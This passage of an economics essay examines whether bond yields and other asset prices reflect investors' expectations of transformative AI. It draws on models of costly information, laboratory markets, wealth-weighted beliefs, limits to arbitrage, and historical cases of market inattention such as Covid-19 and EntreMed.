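In their model, an asset pays u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost *c* for research, while ε is luck that nobody can predict. Traders who do not pay can still learn something about θ from the price, because those who have paid buy more when θ is high. The price is an imperfect guide, since the supply of the asset also varies for unrelated reasons. Traders keep paying for research until being informed is no better than being uninformed. At that point,

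Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left-hand side compares the uncertainty of a trader who sees only the price with that of a trader who has done the research. The *a* is a trader's aversion to risking an extra dollar. If research is free, the ratio is one and the price reveals everything research could. If *ac* is 0.1, a trader who only watches the price is left with 22% more variance than one who does the research.

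Research can also be too expensive for anyone to buy. If it would halve the variance of the asset's payoff, nobody pays for it when *ac* is above about 0.35, and the price then contains nothing that the research would have revealed. Standard economics therefore gives some support to the argument from trader cognition, because rational traders can leave a question unexamined, and the price will then not respond to evidence about it.

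The support is only partial, because uninformed traders in this model still know what values θ might take and how likely each one is. If evidence like today's leads to transformative AI a fifth of the time, they allow for a 20% chance even though none of them has examined the evidence. Their ignorance makes the price less precise but doesn't bias it. The commenter was instead describing traders whose models leave out the outcome altogether, which pushes the implied probability towards zero.

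The cost of research also seems too small to explain why funds would not have studied the question. Most of the arguments about AI timelines are free to read. Suppose a hedge fund would have to spend $5 million on analysts to judge them properly. Chow and colleagues put the value of correcting Treasury prices at $1 trillion or more, so capturing just 0.001% of that would bring in at least $10 million. If funds have not done the research, it is more likely because they doubt they could collect the profit or have never thought the idea worth investigating.

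### Combining facts and drawing conclusions

The classic defence of prices as a source of knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that prices combine knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and that no single person holds. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world start to use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

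This works because each fact gives somebody a reason to buy or sell tin. The mine's owner has less to offer, and the inventor of the new use wants to buy more. Neither has to understand the world market. The rise in lithium shares after the hydrogen bomb tests may be a similar case. Investors who knew about unusual orders for lithium could have bought the shares without knowing how to build a bomb.

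A conclusion that nobody has drawn gives nobody a reason to trade. Imagine three people who each know one thing:

- An engineer knows that AI systems will soon be able to do most scientific research.
- An electricity planner knows that there will be enough power to run millions of them.
- An economist knows that growth would accelerate enormously if machines could do research cheaply and on a huge scale.

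Together these facts imply that long-term real interest rates should be much higher, at least on the consumption-smoothing theory. But the engineer buys shares in an AI developer and the planner buys shares in a power company. The economist doesn't know that the condition for rapid growth is about to be met, so does nothing. Nobody sells 30-year bonds, so their yield doesn't change.

A fourth person could notice that AI and power shares have risen, talk to the economist and work out what this means for bonds. The bond price would then start to move, but only because somebody had done the modelling. Hayek's argument gives good reason to expect share prices to combine scattered facts about chips, electricity and customers, but much less reason to expect bond prices to reflect a conclusion about economic growth that no bond trader has reached.

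### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, economists can give different traders different facts and check whether the price combines them. The best-known experiments are in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, a 1983 working paper by Plott and Sunder that was published in *Econometrica* in 1988. Plott and Sunder ran 11 markets with students in the US and India. Eight or twelve students traded in each market and earned real money.

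The students bought and sold a security whose payout depended on whether a hidden state was x, y or z. If it was x, half of them learned that it was not y and the other half learned that it was not z. No student knew the answer. They could have worked it out immediately by pooling their clues, but they were allowed to communicate only through bids and offers.

In one of these markets, the three states had probabilities of 35%, 20% and 45%. Half of the students would receive 70, 160 or 300 units of experimental money for each security they held, depending on the state. The other half would receive 230, 90 or 60. Suppose the state was y. A student in the first group who knew only that it was not x would expect a payout of

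(0.20 × 160 + 0.45 × 300) / 0.65 ≈ 257

and would be willing to pay almost that much. If the price combined everyone's clues, it would be 160, because that is the most that anybody could receive in state y. Economists call 160 the rational expectations price. A price near 257 would show that the students were relying on their own clues and learning nothing from each other.

Plott and Sunder initially expected the market price to match the rational expectations prediction. But in markets like this one, where students received different payouts from a single security, the price combined very little of their information. Prices combined information well in two other designs, one where all students received the same payouts and one where they traded three separate securities, each of which paid out in only one of the states.

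Separate securities could help traders combine what they know. If the state is x, students who know that it is not y have no reason to hold the security that pays in y, so its price falls. Students who know only that the state is not z can see that price fall and work out that the state must be x. With a single security that pays different traders different amounts, a high bid is much harder to interpret, because the bidder may have good news about the state or may just receive more in every likely case. Plott and Sunder suspected that markets combine information better when traders can tell why other people are trading.

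Thirty-year bonds resemble the design that failed. A bond pays out in nearly every future, so there is no separate price for the futures in which AI transforms the economy. Bond buyers also have different motives, so when a pension fund buys inflation-linked bonds, other traders can't easily tell whether it expects slow growth or needs to cover the pensions it has promised.

Even the successful designs now look less reliable. Only five of the 11 markets used them, two with separate securities and three with identical payouts. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues note in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* that recent experiments have raised doubts about how robust the original results were. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a largely failed attempt to replicate the main findings with enough data to give a reliable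 answer. Under the original conditions, the rational expectations price is very unlikely to describe trading better than a model in which people use only their own clues. A new design that combined features of the original ones did aggregate information robustly, so markets can combine scattered facts, but they seem to need the right conditions.

Professional bond traders have more experience than these students, far more money at stake and much longer to think. But the students had an easier problem, because they knew all three possible states and the probability of each, and they needed only one step of elimination to find the answer. A bond trader who has never considered transformative AI is like a student who doesn't know that state z exists.

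*Information Aggregation and the Cognitive Make-up of Market Participants* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, 2021) found that laboratory markets combined information much better when all the traders were highly skilled at reasoning and everyone knew it. Skill was measured with tests of traits such as cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that seems obvious but may be wrong. Skilled traders need to trust each other's reasoning before they can learn from the price. Most bond traders would probably do well on such tests, but a trader who believes the others have never thought about transformative AI has no reason to treat a low yield as evidence against it, however clever they are.

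## Estimating how far an informed minority moves the price

Some investors model transformative AI, and their trades affect prices even if most traders have never considered it. Chow and colleagues suggest crudely treating an asset price as an average across investors, weighted by their wealth. A small, wealthy group that expects transformative AI soon should then have some effect on long-term interest rates. The size of that effect depends on how much of their wealth they bet and how other investors respond.

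### Weighting beliefs by wealth

The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Take a trader with wealth *w* who gives the event probability *q* and can buy or sell contracts at price π. After buying *x* contracts, the trader will have w + x(1 − π) if the event happens and w − xπ if it doesn't. With log utility, the trader chooses the *x* that maximises

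q ln(w + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xπ)

which gives

x = w(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

Traders buy when they think the event is likelier than the price implies, sell when they think it is less likely, and trade in proportion to their wealth. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so the *x*'s of all traders must add up to zero. That happens only at

π = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The price is the capital-weighted belief. If traders with 2% of the capital think the event has a 50% chance and the rest think it has a 0.5% chance, the price is

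0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0149

or about 1.5 cents. Without the minority it would be half a cent. A group with a fiftieth of the money has tripled the price, which is still nowhere near the 50 cents they think the contract is worth.

Believers can't push the price further because they are already betting as much as they are willing to. At this price, they spend 49% of their wealth on contracts that they think have an even chance of expiring worthless. Sceptics would lose two-thirds of their wealth if the event happened, a risk no real pension fund would accept. If sceptics bet more cautiously than the model assumes, the minority has more influence than its 2% share suggests.

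Bonds work slightly differently because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so believers can act on their view only by spending more now and holding fewer bonds. With log utility and fixed output, the bond price still reflects an average of people's beliefs, weighted by their shares of current spending. If the believers above account for 2% of spending, the bond loses 1.49% of its value. By the inversion formula, that adds 0.05 percentage points to a 30-year yield, of which the minority contributes about 0.03. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from everything else that moves yields.

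### One price, many sets of beliefs

Even when the capital-weighted formula holds exactly, very different groups of traders can produce the same price.

| Share of capital held by believers | Their probability | Everyone else's probability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.49% | – | 1.49 cents |
| 14.9% | 10% | 0% | 1.49 cents |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.49 cents |
| 1.49% | 100% | 0% | 1.49 cents |

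In the top row, everyone has considered the event and thinks it unlikely. In the bottom row, a few people are certain of it and nobody else gives it any chance. The price is the same in both cases, even though someone who wants to know whether experts expect the event would draw opposite conclusions from them.

Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that the price may not equal traders' average belief. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, so they bet their whole budget on one side. At a price of π dollars, a dollar bet on the event buys 1/π contracts, and a dollar bet against it buys 1/(1 − π). The number of contracts on each side matches only when the share of money bet on the event equals π. A price of 2 cents therefore means that people with 2% of the money think the chance is above 2%, but the price would be the same whether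 they thought it was 3% or 99%.

With these traders, the earlier example gives a price of 2 cents instead of 1.5. More generally, at a price of π, the capital-weighted belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². That range is 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, and 0.04% to 4% at a price of 2 cents.

Few people bet everything they have whenever they see a small edge. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derives the log-utility result and shows that prices usually stay close to the average belief under a broad range of other assumptions. Its result is the better guide to ordinary contracts, such as those on elections. But when most people consider an event remote, a small gap in cents can be a large proportional error. A move from 1.5 to 2 cents is trivial to a trader, but it raises the estimated probability by a third.

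### Whether a few careful traders can set the price

There is some evidence that a small group of traders can influence a price much more than its share of the money suggests. In 1988, economists at the University of Iowa opened a market in which people used their own money to trade shares linked to the candidates' votes in the US presidential election. Forsythe, Nelson, Neumann and colleagues (1992) found in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* that many traders let their politics affect their trades. Supporters of George Bush and Michael Dukakis tended to buy shares in their own candidate. The market still forecast the result more accurately than the opinion polls did.

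Forsythe and colleagues explained this with the marginal-trader hypothesis. A minority of traders showed little political bias and kept making offers close to the current price. Because trades happened at the prices they offered, their judgement affected the market price more than the partisans' did.

In the Iowa market, Bush supporters and Dukakis supporters made mistakes in opposite directions, so much of the bias cancelled out and the careful traders only had to correct the remainder. But if most bond investors leave transformative AI out of their models, their errors all point the same way, and traders with short timelines would have to outweigh everyone else.

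Readers of the essay by Chow and colleagues debated how far an informed minority can move prices. Halperin wrote that "Market prices are not a democracy", because the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading and so determine the price. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked him to describe a world in which most hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires reject the idea that AGI will arrive within 30 years, but prices imply that it will. Shah thought the sceptics would take the other side of every trade and determine the price because they have more money.

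Halperin's side could point to the lithium shares of 1954, which rose although few people knew what was in the bomb. But most investors at the time probably had no opinion on the matter, so they had no reason to resist a rising price. Shah's bankers do have an opinion. To see how much this matters, let the sceptics in the earlier example form their beliefs partly from the price, giving it weight *k* and their own estimate of 0.5% the remaining weight. The price then has to satisfy

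π = 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × (kπ + (1 − k) × 0.005)

| Weight that the majority gives to the price | Resulting price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 cents |
| 0.5 | 2.4 cents |
| 0.9 | 8.9 cents |
| 1 | 50 cents |

If everyone else defers completely, traders with 2% of the capital set the price on their own. Halperin made a similar point when he said that prices can move without much trading. He cited the no-trade theorem, under which rational people won't trade with someone whose only motive is better information and instead change their own valuation. The critic he was answering replied that plenty of investors would gladly trade against a price that reflected an expectation of AGI.

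Investors in the bond market seem unlikely to defer to an informed minority. When a few funds sell 30-year bonds, other investors see only a slightly higher yield and have no particular reason to connect it with AI.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, interviewed Halperin and concluded that the market was aggregating the views of the general public, not those of X users. This seems to contradict Halperin's claim that the market is not a democracy. But Roytburg also describes a survey he helped run, covering groups from ordinary people to AI researchers, in which most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. If researchers and the public largely agree, giving one group's beliefs more weight would barely change the price.

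### How money moves to better forecasters

Capital weights are a sensible way to combine opinions only if the people with the most money tend to be right. Markets have a mechanism that pushes in this direction. In the log-utility model, each settled contract multiplies a trader's wealth by

(the probability the trader gave to what happened) / (the price of what happened)

Better forecasters gain wealth relative to worse ones each time a contract settles. If one group always gives a 60% chance to the outcome that occurs and the other gives it 50%, the better group's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 relative to the other's with every contract. Starting with 2% of the capital, the better group has more than half after 22 contracts, or five and a half years of quarterly results.

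Transformative AI is different because it can happen only once and hasn't happened yet. Suppose a contract, renewed every year, pays if transformative AI arrives during that year. Believers give it a 5% chance each year and sceptics 0.05%. The believers lose money every year it doesn't arrive, and after ten such years their share of the capital has fallen from 2% to 1.2%.

The believers could be exactly right and still lose wealth to the sceptics for years, because an event with a 5% annual chance has a 60% chance of not happening in ten years. During that time, the sceptics gain influence over the market price even though their estimate is wrong. If transformative AI then arrives in the eleventh year, the believers' wealth rises a hundredfold relative to the sceptics', but by then the forecast is no longer useful, and the money may not be either.

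The performance of AI companies gives investors some feedback before transformative AI arrives. Carl Shulman, who has written widely about advanced AI, noted in a comment on *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) that people who foresaw how AI would improve with scale had already made a lot of money from NVIDIA, DeepMind and OpenAI. He added that expectations could keep rising with each advance.

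This moves capital towards people who take AI seriously, but doesn't reward them for being right about extinction or 30% growth. An investor who bought NVIDIA in 2023 because they expected a good decade for chips earned the same return as one who expected the economy to double every three years, and nothing has happened yet to show which forecast was more accurate.

### From a belief to a trade

Fund managers who expect transformative AI may also have little reason or freedom to trade bonds on that belief. Many of the largest holders of long-term bonds are pension funds and similar institutions. As one reader of Chow and colleagues noted, a pension fund manager who expects transformative AI gains almost nothing by selling the fund's bonds. The manager can trade on this belief in a personal account, but the amounts are tiny. Banks and pension funds also hold some government bonds because regulations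 require or encourage it, regardless of what their managers expect.

Investors who are free to choose may not be betting on the distant future. The same reader thought that a typical buyer of a 30-year bond expects to sell it within five to ten years and is mainly guessing where interest rates will be by then. Such a buyer may have no view about 2050.

Finally, a believer with money and freedom has to choose to bet on bond prices rather than on other assets. Some have done so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds, according to Chow and colleagues. But Shulman said the investors he knew with short timelines were buying AI shares because they expected better returns. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that the effect of short timelines should therefore appear first in share prices, if anywhere.

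The shares that informed traders choose also affect what outsiders can infer. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in early September 2026, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said over a holiday weekend that it was AGI. On the next trading day, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% and SoftBank rose 2%, but NVIDIA fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that traders were selling NVIDIA to fund purchases of companies more dependent on OpenAI. If he is right, some of the people most excited by the model were pushing NVIDIA's share price down.

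These steps can remove nearly all of a minority's influence. Suppose believers again own 2% of the capital. If a fifth of their money is free for a bet lasting many years, and a tenth of that goes into bonds, only 0.04% of all capital is bet on their belief in the bond market. If everyone else puts the probability at 0.5%, the capital-weighted belief rises to 0.52%, and the 30-year yield rises by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

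### How much money acts on short timelines

Only one participant in the 2023 debate estimated how much investors' capital was acting on the view that AGI would arrive by the 2030s. In a comment on the essay by Chow and colleagues, the participant put it at probably less than $1 trillion, a judgement based partly on how rarely financial analysts discussed AGI or gave it a probability. Even $1 trillion would buy only a small fraction of the shares in chip, cloud and AI companies at existing prices. If the buyers pushed prices up much further, a larger group of owners who didn't share their view would sell.

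Jakob puts the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more, so believers with $1 trillion would hold at most 0.2% of total wealth. If they all gave AGI a 50% chance and everyone else gave it 0.5%, the average probability, weighted by capital, would be about 0.6%.

The participant compared this with the betting markets after the 2020 US election, where people could still bet that Donald Trump would overturn the result. Well-informed traders, including the participant, made a lot of money betting against him, but for a while partisan bettors had enough money to keep the price wrong. The winners ended up with slightly more capital for correcting the next mistake. For example, buying a contract at 90 cents and collecting $1 earns a trader 11%, which is an excellent return for a few weeks but far too little to give a small group control of the market.

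Halperin objected that PredictIt, a political betting site, capped how much each trader could bet, whereas government bond markets are vastly larger and have no such cap. The participant replied that prices were also wrong on uncapped cryptocurrency markets, where some traders made hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The hassle of trading there had probably kept institutions away. Halperin's argument is stronger on market quality, because large funds trade Treasuries every day. But the analogy was about whether the informed traders had enough money to outweigh the other side, and a bigger market makes that harder.

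Since then, at least one investor has built a large fund on an explicit belief in short timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive much sooner than most people thought, and then started an investment fund. According to the investment site Stockopedia, the fund began with $255 million and two years later reported holdings valued at $13.7 billion in a regulatory filing.

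Those figures don't measure the fund's profits. The increase could include new money from clients. The filing, known as a 13F, also counts options at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the options cost. A 13F leaves out short sales and government bonds, so it wouldn't show whether the fund was betting against Treasuries. Even if all $13.7 billion were such a bet, it would equal only about 0.04% of marketable Treasury debt.

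Aschenbrenner's fund had recently bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD and Oracle. He had predicted that the main constraint on AI would shift from computing to power, energy and materials, so he could expect AGI soon and still doubt that chip companies were worth their price. The options might also be insurance for other positions. In either case, NVIDIA's share price is a poor guide to his views on AI timelines.

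People at AI labs may now have much more money. By early December 2026, estimates of Anthropic's value ranged from about $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion. If people with short timelines own a fifth of the company, their stake is worth between $280 billion and $440 billion, and they may also own shares in OpenAI and chip companies. The 2023 ceiling of $1 trillion could be out of date. But most of this wealth is in AI shares, and many of Anthropic's shareholders can't sell yet. The wealth has little effect on bond yields unless its owners spend heavily or borrow against their shares.

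### How far a trade moves the price

One reader doubted that even a few billion dollars a year from well-informed traders would move the bond market enough to stand out from the noise. The reader asked how much money it would take, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into the US stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. The effect is large because many funds follow fixed rules about how much to hold in shares. Suppose every fund keeps 80% of its money in shares and 20% in cash. If a client adds $1 to one fund, that fund wants to spend 80 cents of it on shares. The other funds follow the same rule and have no spare shares to sell, so prices rise until cash is again 20% of the total. Shares must gain $4 in value to balance the extra $1 of cash, which is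 $5 for each dollar the fund meant to spend on shares.

There is no reason to expect the same multiplier for TIPS, but applying it gives a sense of scale. The TIPS market is worth $2.16 trillion, and a long-dated TIPS fund loses about 20% of its value when real yields rise by one percentage point.

| Amount of TIPS that believers sell | Share of the market | Rise in long-term real yield if the multiplier is 1 | If it is 5 |
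|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.01 points | 0.06 points |
| $13.7 billion | 0.6% | 0.03 points | 0.16 points |
| $100 billion | 4.6% | 0.23 points | 1.2 points |

The true effect is probably nearer the low end. The stock market has few close substitutes, but TIPS and ordinary Treasuries are similar enough that a fall in TIPS prices would attract buyers from the ordinary Treasury market, which is almost 15 times as large. On these figures, the reader was right that a few billion dollars would have no noticeable effect. A hundred billion might have one, but it would be much smaller than the three percentage points that Chow and colleagues associate with the Cotra timeline.

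A large price impact would not make the bond market a better forecaster, because the more easily money moves a price, the more the price reflects who happened to be buying. If $100 billion from believers in transformative AI can raise yields by a percentage point, $100 billion from pension funds that need inflation protection can lower them by the same amount.

### Whether the bet can pay

Well-informed investors might also stay out of the market because they have nothing to gain from trading. Jakob developed this argument in his April 2023 post. He imagines a machine that takes $1 and is certain to pay back $100 later, plus compensation for however long that takes. Investors who don't mind when the money arrives will pay $99 for the machine today, so knowledge of the future affects the present price. Now suppose the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, whenever that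 is. Money is then useless to the machine's owner, so nobody wants to be the last to own it. The owner before that therefore can't find a buyer, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so the machine's price today is zero.

Jakob concludes that a bet on higher interest rates succeeds only if most consumers realise that transformative AI is near, do so early enough for the trader to enjoy the profit, and respond by saving less rather than more.

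Without such bets, only extra spending can raise rates, and the rich can't spend enough to do it. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its GDP each year, and in 2023 those savings were at least $25 trillion. A billionaire spending a $100 billion fortune over ten years would reduce global savings by about 0.04% each year. Jakob estimates that roughly tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before interest rates moved. He therefore compares interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe, not of the best-informed investors. This fits the bond calculation above, which weighted each person by their share of current spending.

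Caleb Maresca, who later developed models of AI and interest rates, replied in a comment that backward reasoning can work in the trader's favour. If consumers will cut their saving one day before transformative AI arrives, traders should bet against bonds two days before. Other traders, expecting that, should bet against them three days before, and so on back to the present. Similarly, inflation rises as soon as a government promises to print money next month.

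Maresca's chain has to start from a date when yields have risen and money is still useful, and every trader has to trust the next one. If each of ten links has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 35% chance. One reader of Chow and colleagues suggested that perhaps 3% of investors are open to the idea of AGI, and that once they have all made the bet, nobody is left to push yields higher. Later investors would then be stuck with the position for years. Anyone who foresees this won't join, which gives earlier investors less reason to join too.

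Joel Becker, another participant in both discussions, thought this was too clever. He argued that someone with good reasons to expect transformative AI should also expect other people to come to accept those reasons, and can encourage them by making the case publicly after placing the bet. He found it strange to be confident that AI would upend society but that the few traders needed to move the market would not notice. His argument is persuasive only if signs of transformative AI appear several years before it arrives.

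Maresca also questioned whether money would become useless. Even if everyone were extremely rich, people might still want to be richer than their neighbours or to buy things that only the very richest could afford. Jakob answered that his critics were being inconsistent, since the original essay predicts high interest rates because an extra dollar will be worth so little after transformative AI.

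Under log utility, an extra $1,000 means very little to a trillionaire, but being 10% richer brings the same benefit at any level of wealth. Rapid growth makes a bond's fixed payment nearly worthless, but a trader who wins a bet against bonds and puts the winnings into shares before growth takes off can keep the same proportional advantage, as long as those shares grow with the economy and governments respect property rights. Jakob's argument is therefore much stronger for extinction than for growth.

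### What the trades cost

Chow and colleagues described two easy ways to make the bet. An investor could short LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that owns long-dated TIPS, by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Or the investor could buy TTT, a fund designed to gain three times as much as long-term ordinary Treasuries lose each day. Chow and colleagues estimated that if yields rose by three percentage points, LTPZ would fall by 60% and TTT would return 162%.

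Oliver Habryka, one of the essay's readers, objected that 162% over ten years is about 10% a year, roughly what a share index had returned. TTT had also lost about 85% of its value over the previous decade. In his example, an even chance of gaining 162% or losing 80% gives an average gain of 41%, or 3.5% a year, for an extremely risky investment. Another reader replied that the 162% could arrive within a single year if yields moved quickly. The return depends on when other investors change their minds, and an investor can't work out that date from a belief about AI timelines.

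Selling LTPZ short had its own problem. One reader who looked into it couldn't find a way to short TIPS directly through their broker, and found that borrowing shares in LTPZ cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. If a trader makes 60% when the market wakes up and pays a fee every year until then, the bet breaks even when

annual chance of the market waking up = annual fee / 0.60

That comes to between 7% and 11% a year, excluding the interest the trader earns and owes. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 but thinks markets will ignore it until 2034 should not make this trade in 2023.

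The reader eventually preferred Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on the short-term interest rate for dollar deposits outside the US. Exchanges have since replaced them with contracts on a newer benchmark. The seller of a contract earns $2,500 for each percentage point the rate rises. The reader sold contracts for distant years and bought contracts for 2025, so the combination would gain if rates rose later in the decade, whatever happened to near-term inflation.

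Finding someone to trade with was harder. The reader spent nearly two months trying to sell the December 2032 contract, gradually lowering the asking price, and concluded that nobody was paying attention to it. Contracts for September 2029 were active enough for the reader to trade a decent amount within a few days. This is weak evidence about bond investors' beliefs, but it shows that trading fell off quickly as contract dates got later, and a price at which nobody trades provides little information about 2032.

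Real yields rose by about 1.9 percentage points between the end of 2022 and October 2026, which would have reduced LTPZ's price by roughly 38% by the essay's rough calculation. A borrowing fee of 5% a year would have taken about half of a short seller's gain. A trader who made money this way could have been right about interest rates for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Holding on until the price corrects

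Even a trader who is certain to be right eventually can run out of money first. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this risk especially discourages professionals. They mostly invest other people's money, and clients who can't evaluate a strategy themselves judge it by its recent results. When a wrong price moves further from the correct value, the manager loses money and clients withdraw, just when the opportunity is best.

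A fund with $100 million might short $200 million of long-dated TIPS because its manager expects transformative AI. If a recession first pushes real yields down by one point, those bonds gain about 20% and the fund loses $40 million. To repay clients who never understood the AI argument and now want their money back, the manager has to buy back the bonds, which pushes yields down further. If yields later rise by three points, the fund misses the roughly $120 million that the original position would have earned.

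The hedge-fund trader who commented on the essay by Chow and colleagues similarly argued that a terrorist attack, a pandemic or a nuclear war within two years could ruin a bet on higher yields, however certain an investor was about AI.

Other investors' opinions are themselves a risk. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes two assets that pay the same dividends. Some traders have mistaken and unpredictable opinions about one of them, and the two prices can differ indefinitely. Rational traders know which asset is cheap, but they plan to sell before long, and opinions could be even more mistaken by then. They therefore bet too little to close the gap.

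In many ordinary trades, a fixed date limits this danger. The buyer of an underpriced one-year bond gets the full payment in a year, whatever other people think. A bet on transformative AI guarantees no payment before the event itself, when the money may be useless. Chow and colleagues accept that the trade is not a strict arbitrage, meaning a riskless profit, and that a trader might not be able to keep the position open.

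Borrowing money to spend avoids most of these problems, because the borrower benefits immediately and doesn't need anyone else to change their mind. Shulman reported that investors with short timelines were attracted to cheap 30-year mortgages. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage can wait out a fall in interest rates without putting up more money. But banks lend against a house and an income, and another reader noted that nobody offers large unsecured loans with most of the repayment due more than 15 years later. A believer can borrow a few hundred thousand dollars through a mortgage, which may be worth doing but won't move the yield on a 30-year Treasury bond.

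## Looking for signs that markets attend to distant or unfamiliar outcomes

The timing of a price change can show whether traders had already modelled an outcome. If they had, the price should move when the relevant facts become public. Otherwise, it may not move until a newspaper article or viral essay draws attention to those facts. Outsiders can use this to check the claim that bond traders have never considered transformative AI.

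The test is imperfect because a price can move late when traders need time to confirm a report, and an article that repeats old facts can still matter to a trader who expects others to react to it.

### Covid-19 and the share market

Critics of the 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues pointed to how slowly share prices reacted to the new coronavirus in early 2020. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February, a month after Chinese health authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. It then fell 34% in less than five weeks.

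Some share prices reacted earlier than the index shows. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) compared US companies that did business with China to others in the same industries that did less or none. They adjusted each share's return for its usual sensitivity to the market, and counted how often managers and analysts discussed the virus on conference calls.

| Period in 2020 | Main public news | Shares of companies exposed to China | Market as a whole | Conference calls that discussed the virus |
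|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–17 January | First cases in Wuhan | Slightly weaker than others | Fairly stable | None |
| 21 January – 21 February | Spread between people confirmed | Clearly weaker than others | Fairly stable | Up to about 30% |
| 24 February – 20 March | Lockdowns in Italy, then elsewhere | No significant difference | Steep fall | About 50%, then almost all |

Some traders reacted to the virus before company managers did. Companies with more exposure to China had already started to underperform when United Airlines held the first US conference call to discuss the virus, on 22 January. Their early weakness is more striking because a trade agreement signed on 15 January should have helped many of them.

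The size of the early effect is uncertain. In an earlier summary of their work, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) found that about half of the effect of relying on Chinese suppliers, measured up to 21 February, came in the first part of January. Figures in the later paper, which also include exports to China, imply about a fifth. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure had returns 2.1 percentage points lower over the first two periods combined, and 1.68 points of that came in the second.

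These traders considered which companies depended on Chinese factories and customers, but apparently not what a pandemic would do to the US economy. Until 21 February, the stocks of companies with a lot of debt did no worse than others. Over the next four weeks, as investors started to worry about a recession, each additional standard deviation of debt was associated with returns about 4% lower.

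The delay may have had causes other than inattention. Investors may have expected China to contain the virus, as health authorities had contained SARS in 2003. But even a 10% chance of a 34% fall should have lowered the index by about 3.4%, and it rose by 1.7% between 17 January and 19 February. Either investors thought a severe pandemic very unlikely, or good news offset the risk, or few of them had worked out the consequences. Ramelli and Wagner call Covid-19 a neglected risk, and note that a World Economic Forum report published on 15 January had rated infectious diseases as a fairly unlikely threat. They also warn that news kept arriving in these weeks, so nobody can tell whether investors on a given day were reacting to new information or reacting late to old information.

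The nearest AI equivalents of the companies exposed to China are chip makers and software firms, whose share prices react strongly to AI news. A 30-year bond is more like the index, because its price depends on the whole economy. Active trading in AI shares is therefore weak evidence that bond traders have thought through how AI could affect growth or human survival.

### A cancer story that was five months old

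A clearer case of inattention is the biotechnology company EntreMed. On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times published an article about potential cancer cures that EntreMed had the rights to develop. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52 (Huberman and Regev, 2001, *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*). The journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the potential breakthrough more than five months earlier.

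If investors had understood the finding in November, the article should have had little effect in May. Instead the share price more than quadrupled in a day. It closed above $30 throughout the following three weeks, so the rise was not just a brief buying panic. Other biotechnology shares rose too. Either investors had not carefully assessed the drugs before the article, or they mispriced the shares for weeks afterwards. In either case, one of the two prices was a poor guide to the value of public information.

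EntreMed was a small company, and small companies may be a special case. Ferretti and Pattarin (2008) found that newspaper coverage of already public news could move share prices, even when the newspaper added no spin or emphasis, but only for small companies. They suggest that small investors still got public information mainly from newspapers. Large institutions dominate the market for 30-year Treasury bonds, so a bond trader is less likely to miss a published fact. Institutions can still fail to draw conclusions from facts they know, and the EntreMed case is weak evidence of how often they do.

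### Customers who have already been born

Demographic change offers a better test of whether markets attend to distant outcomes, because investors can forecast it years ahead with little doubt. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) gives the example of a large generation born in 2004, which will need school buses from 2010. If school bus makers face little competition, their profits will rise. An attentive investor buys their shares in 2004, when the births become known. If investors look only five years ahead, they overlook the extra demand until 2005, so the shares go up late.

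DellaVigna and Pollet tested this on 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. They forecast the number of people of each age, used household surveys to estimate what people of each age buy, and combined the two to forecast demand for products such as toys, beer, life insurance and nursing homes. They used only information available at the time.

Predicted demand over the next five years did not forecast share returns, as one would expect if prices already reflected it, but predicted demand five to ten years ahead did. When predicted demand growth in that later period was one percentage point a year higher, the industry's shares returned an extra 5 to 10 percentage points in the current year. Buying the industries with the best long-term demographics and selling those with the worst earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk.

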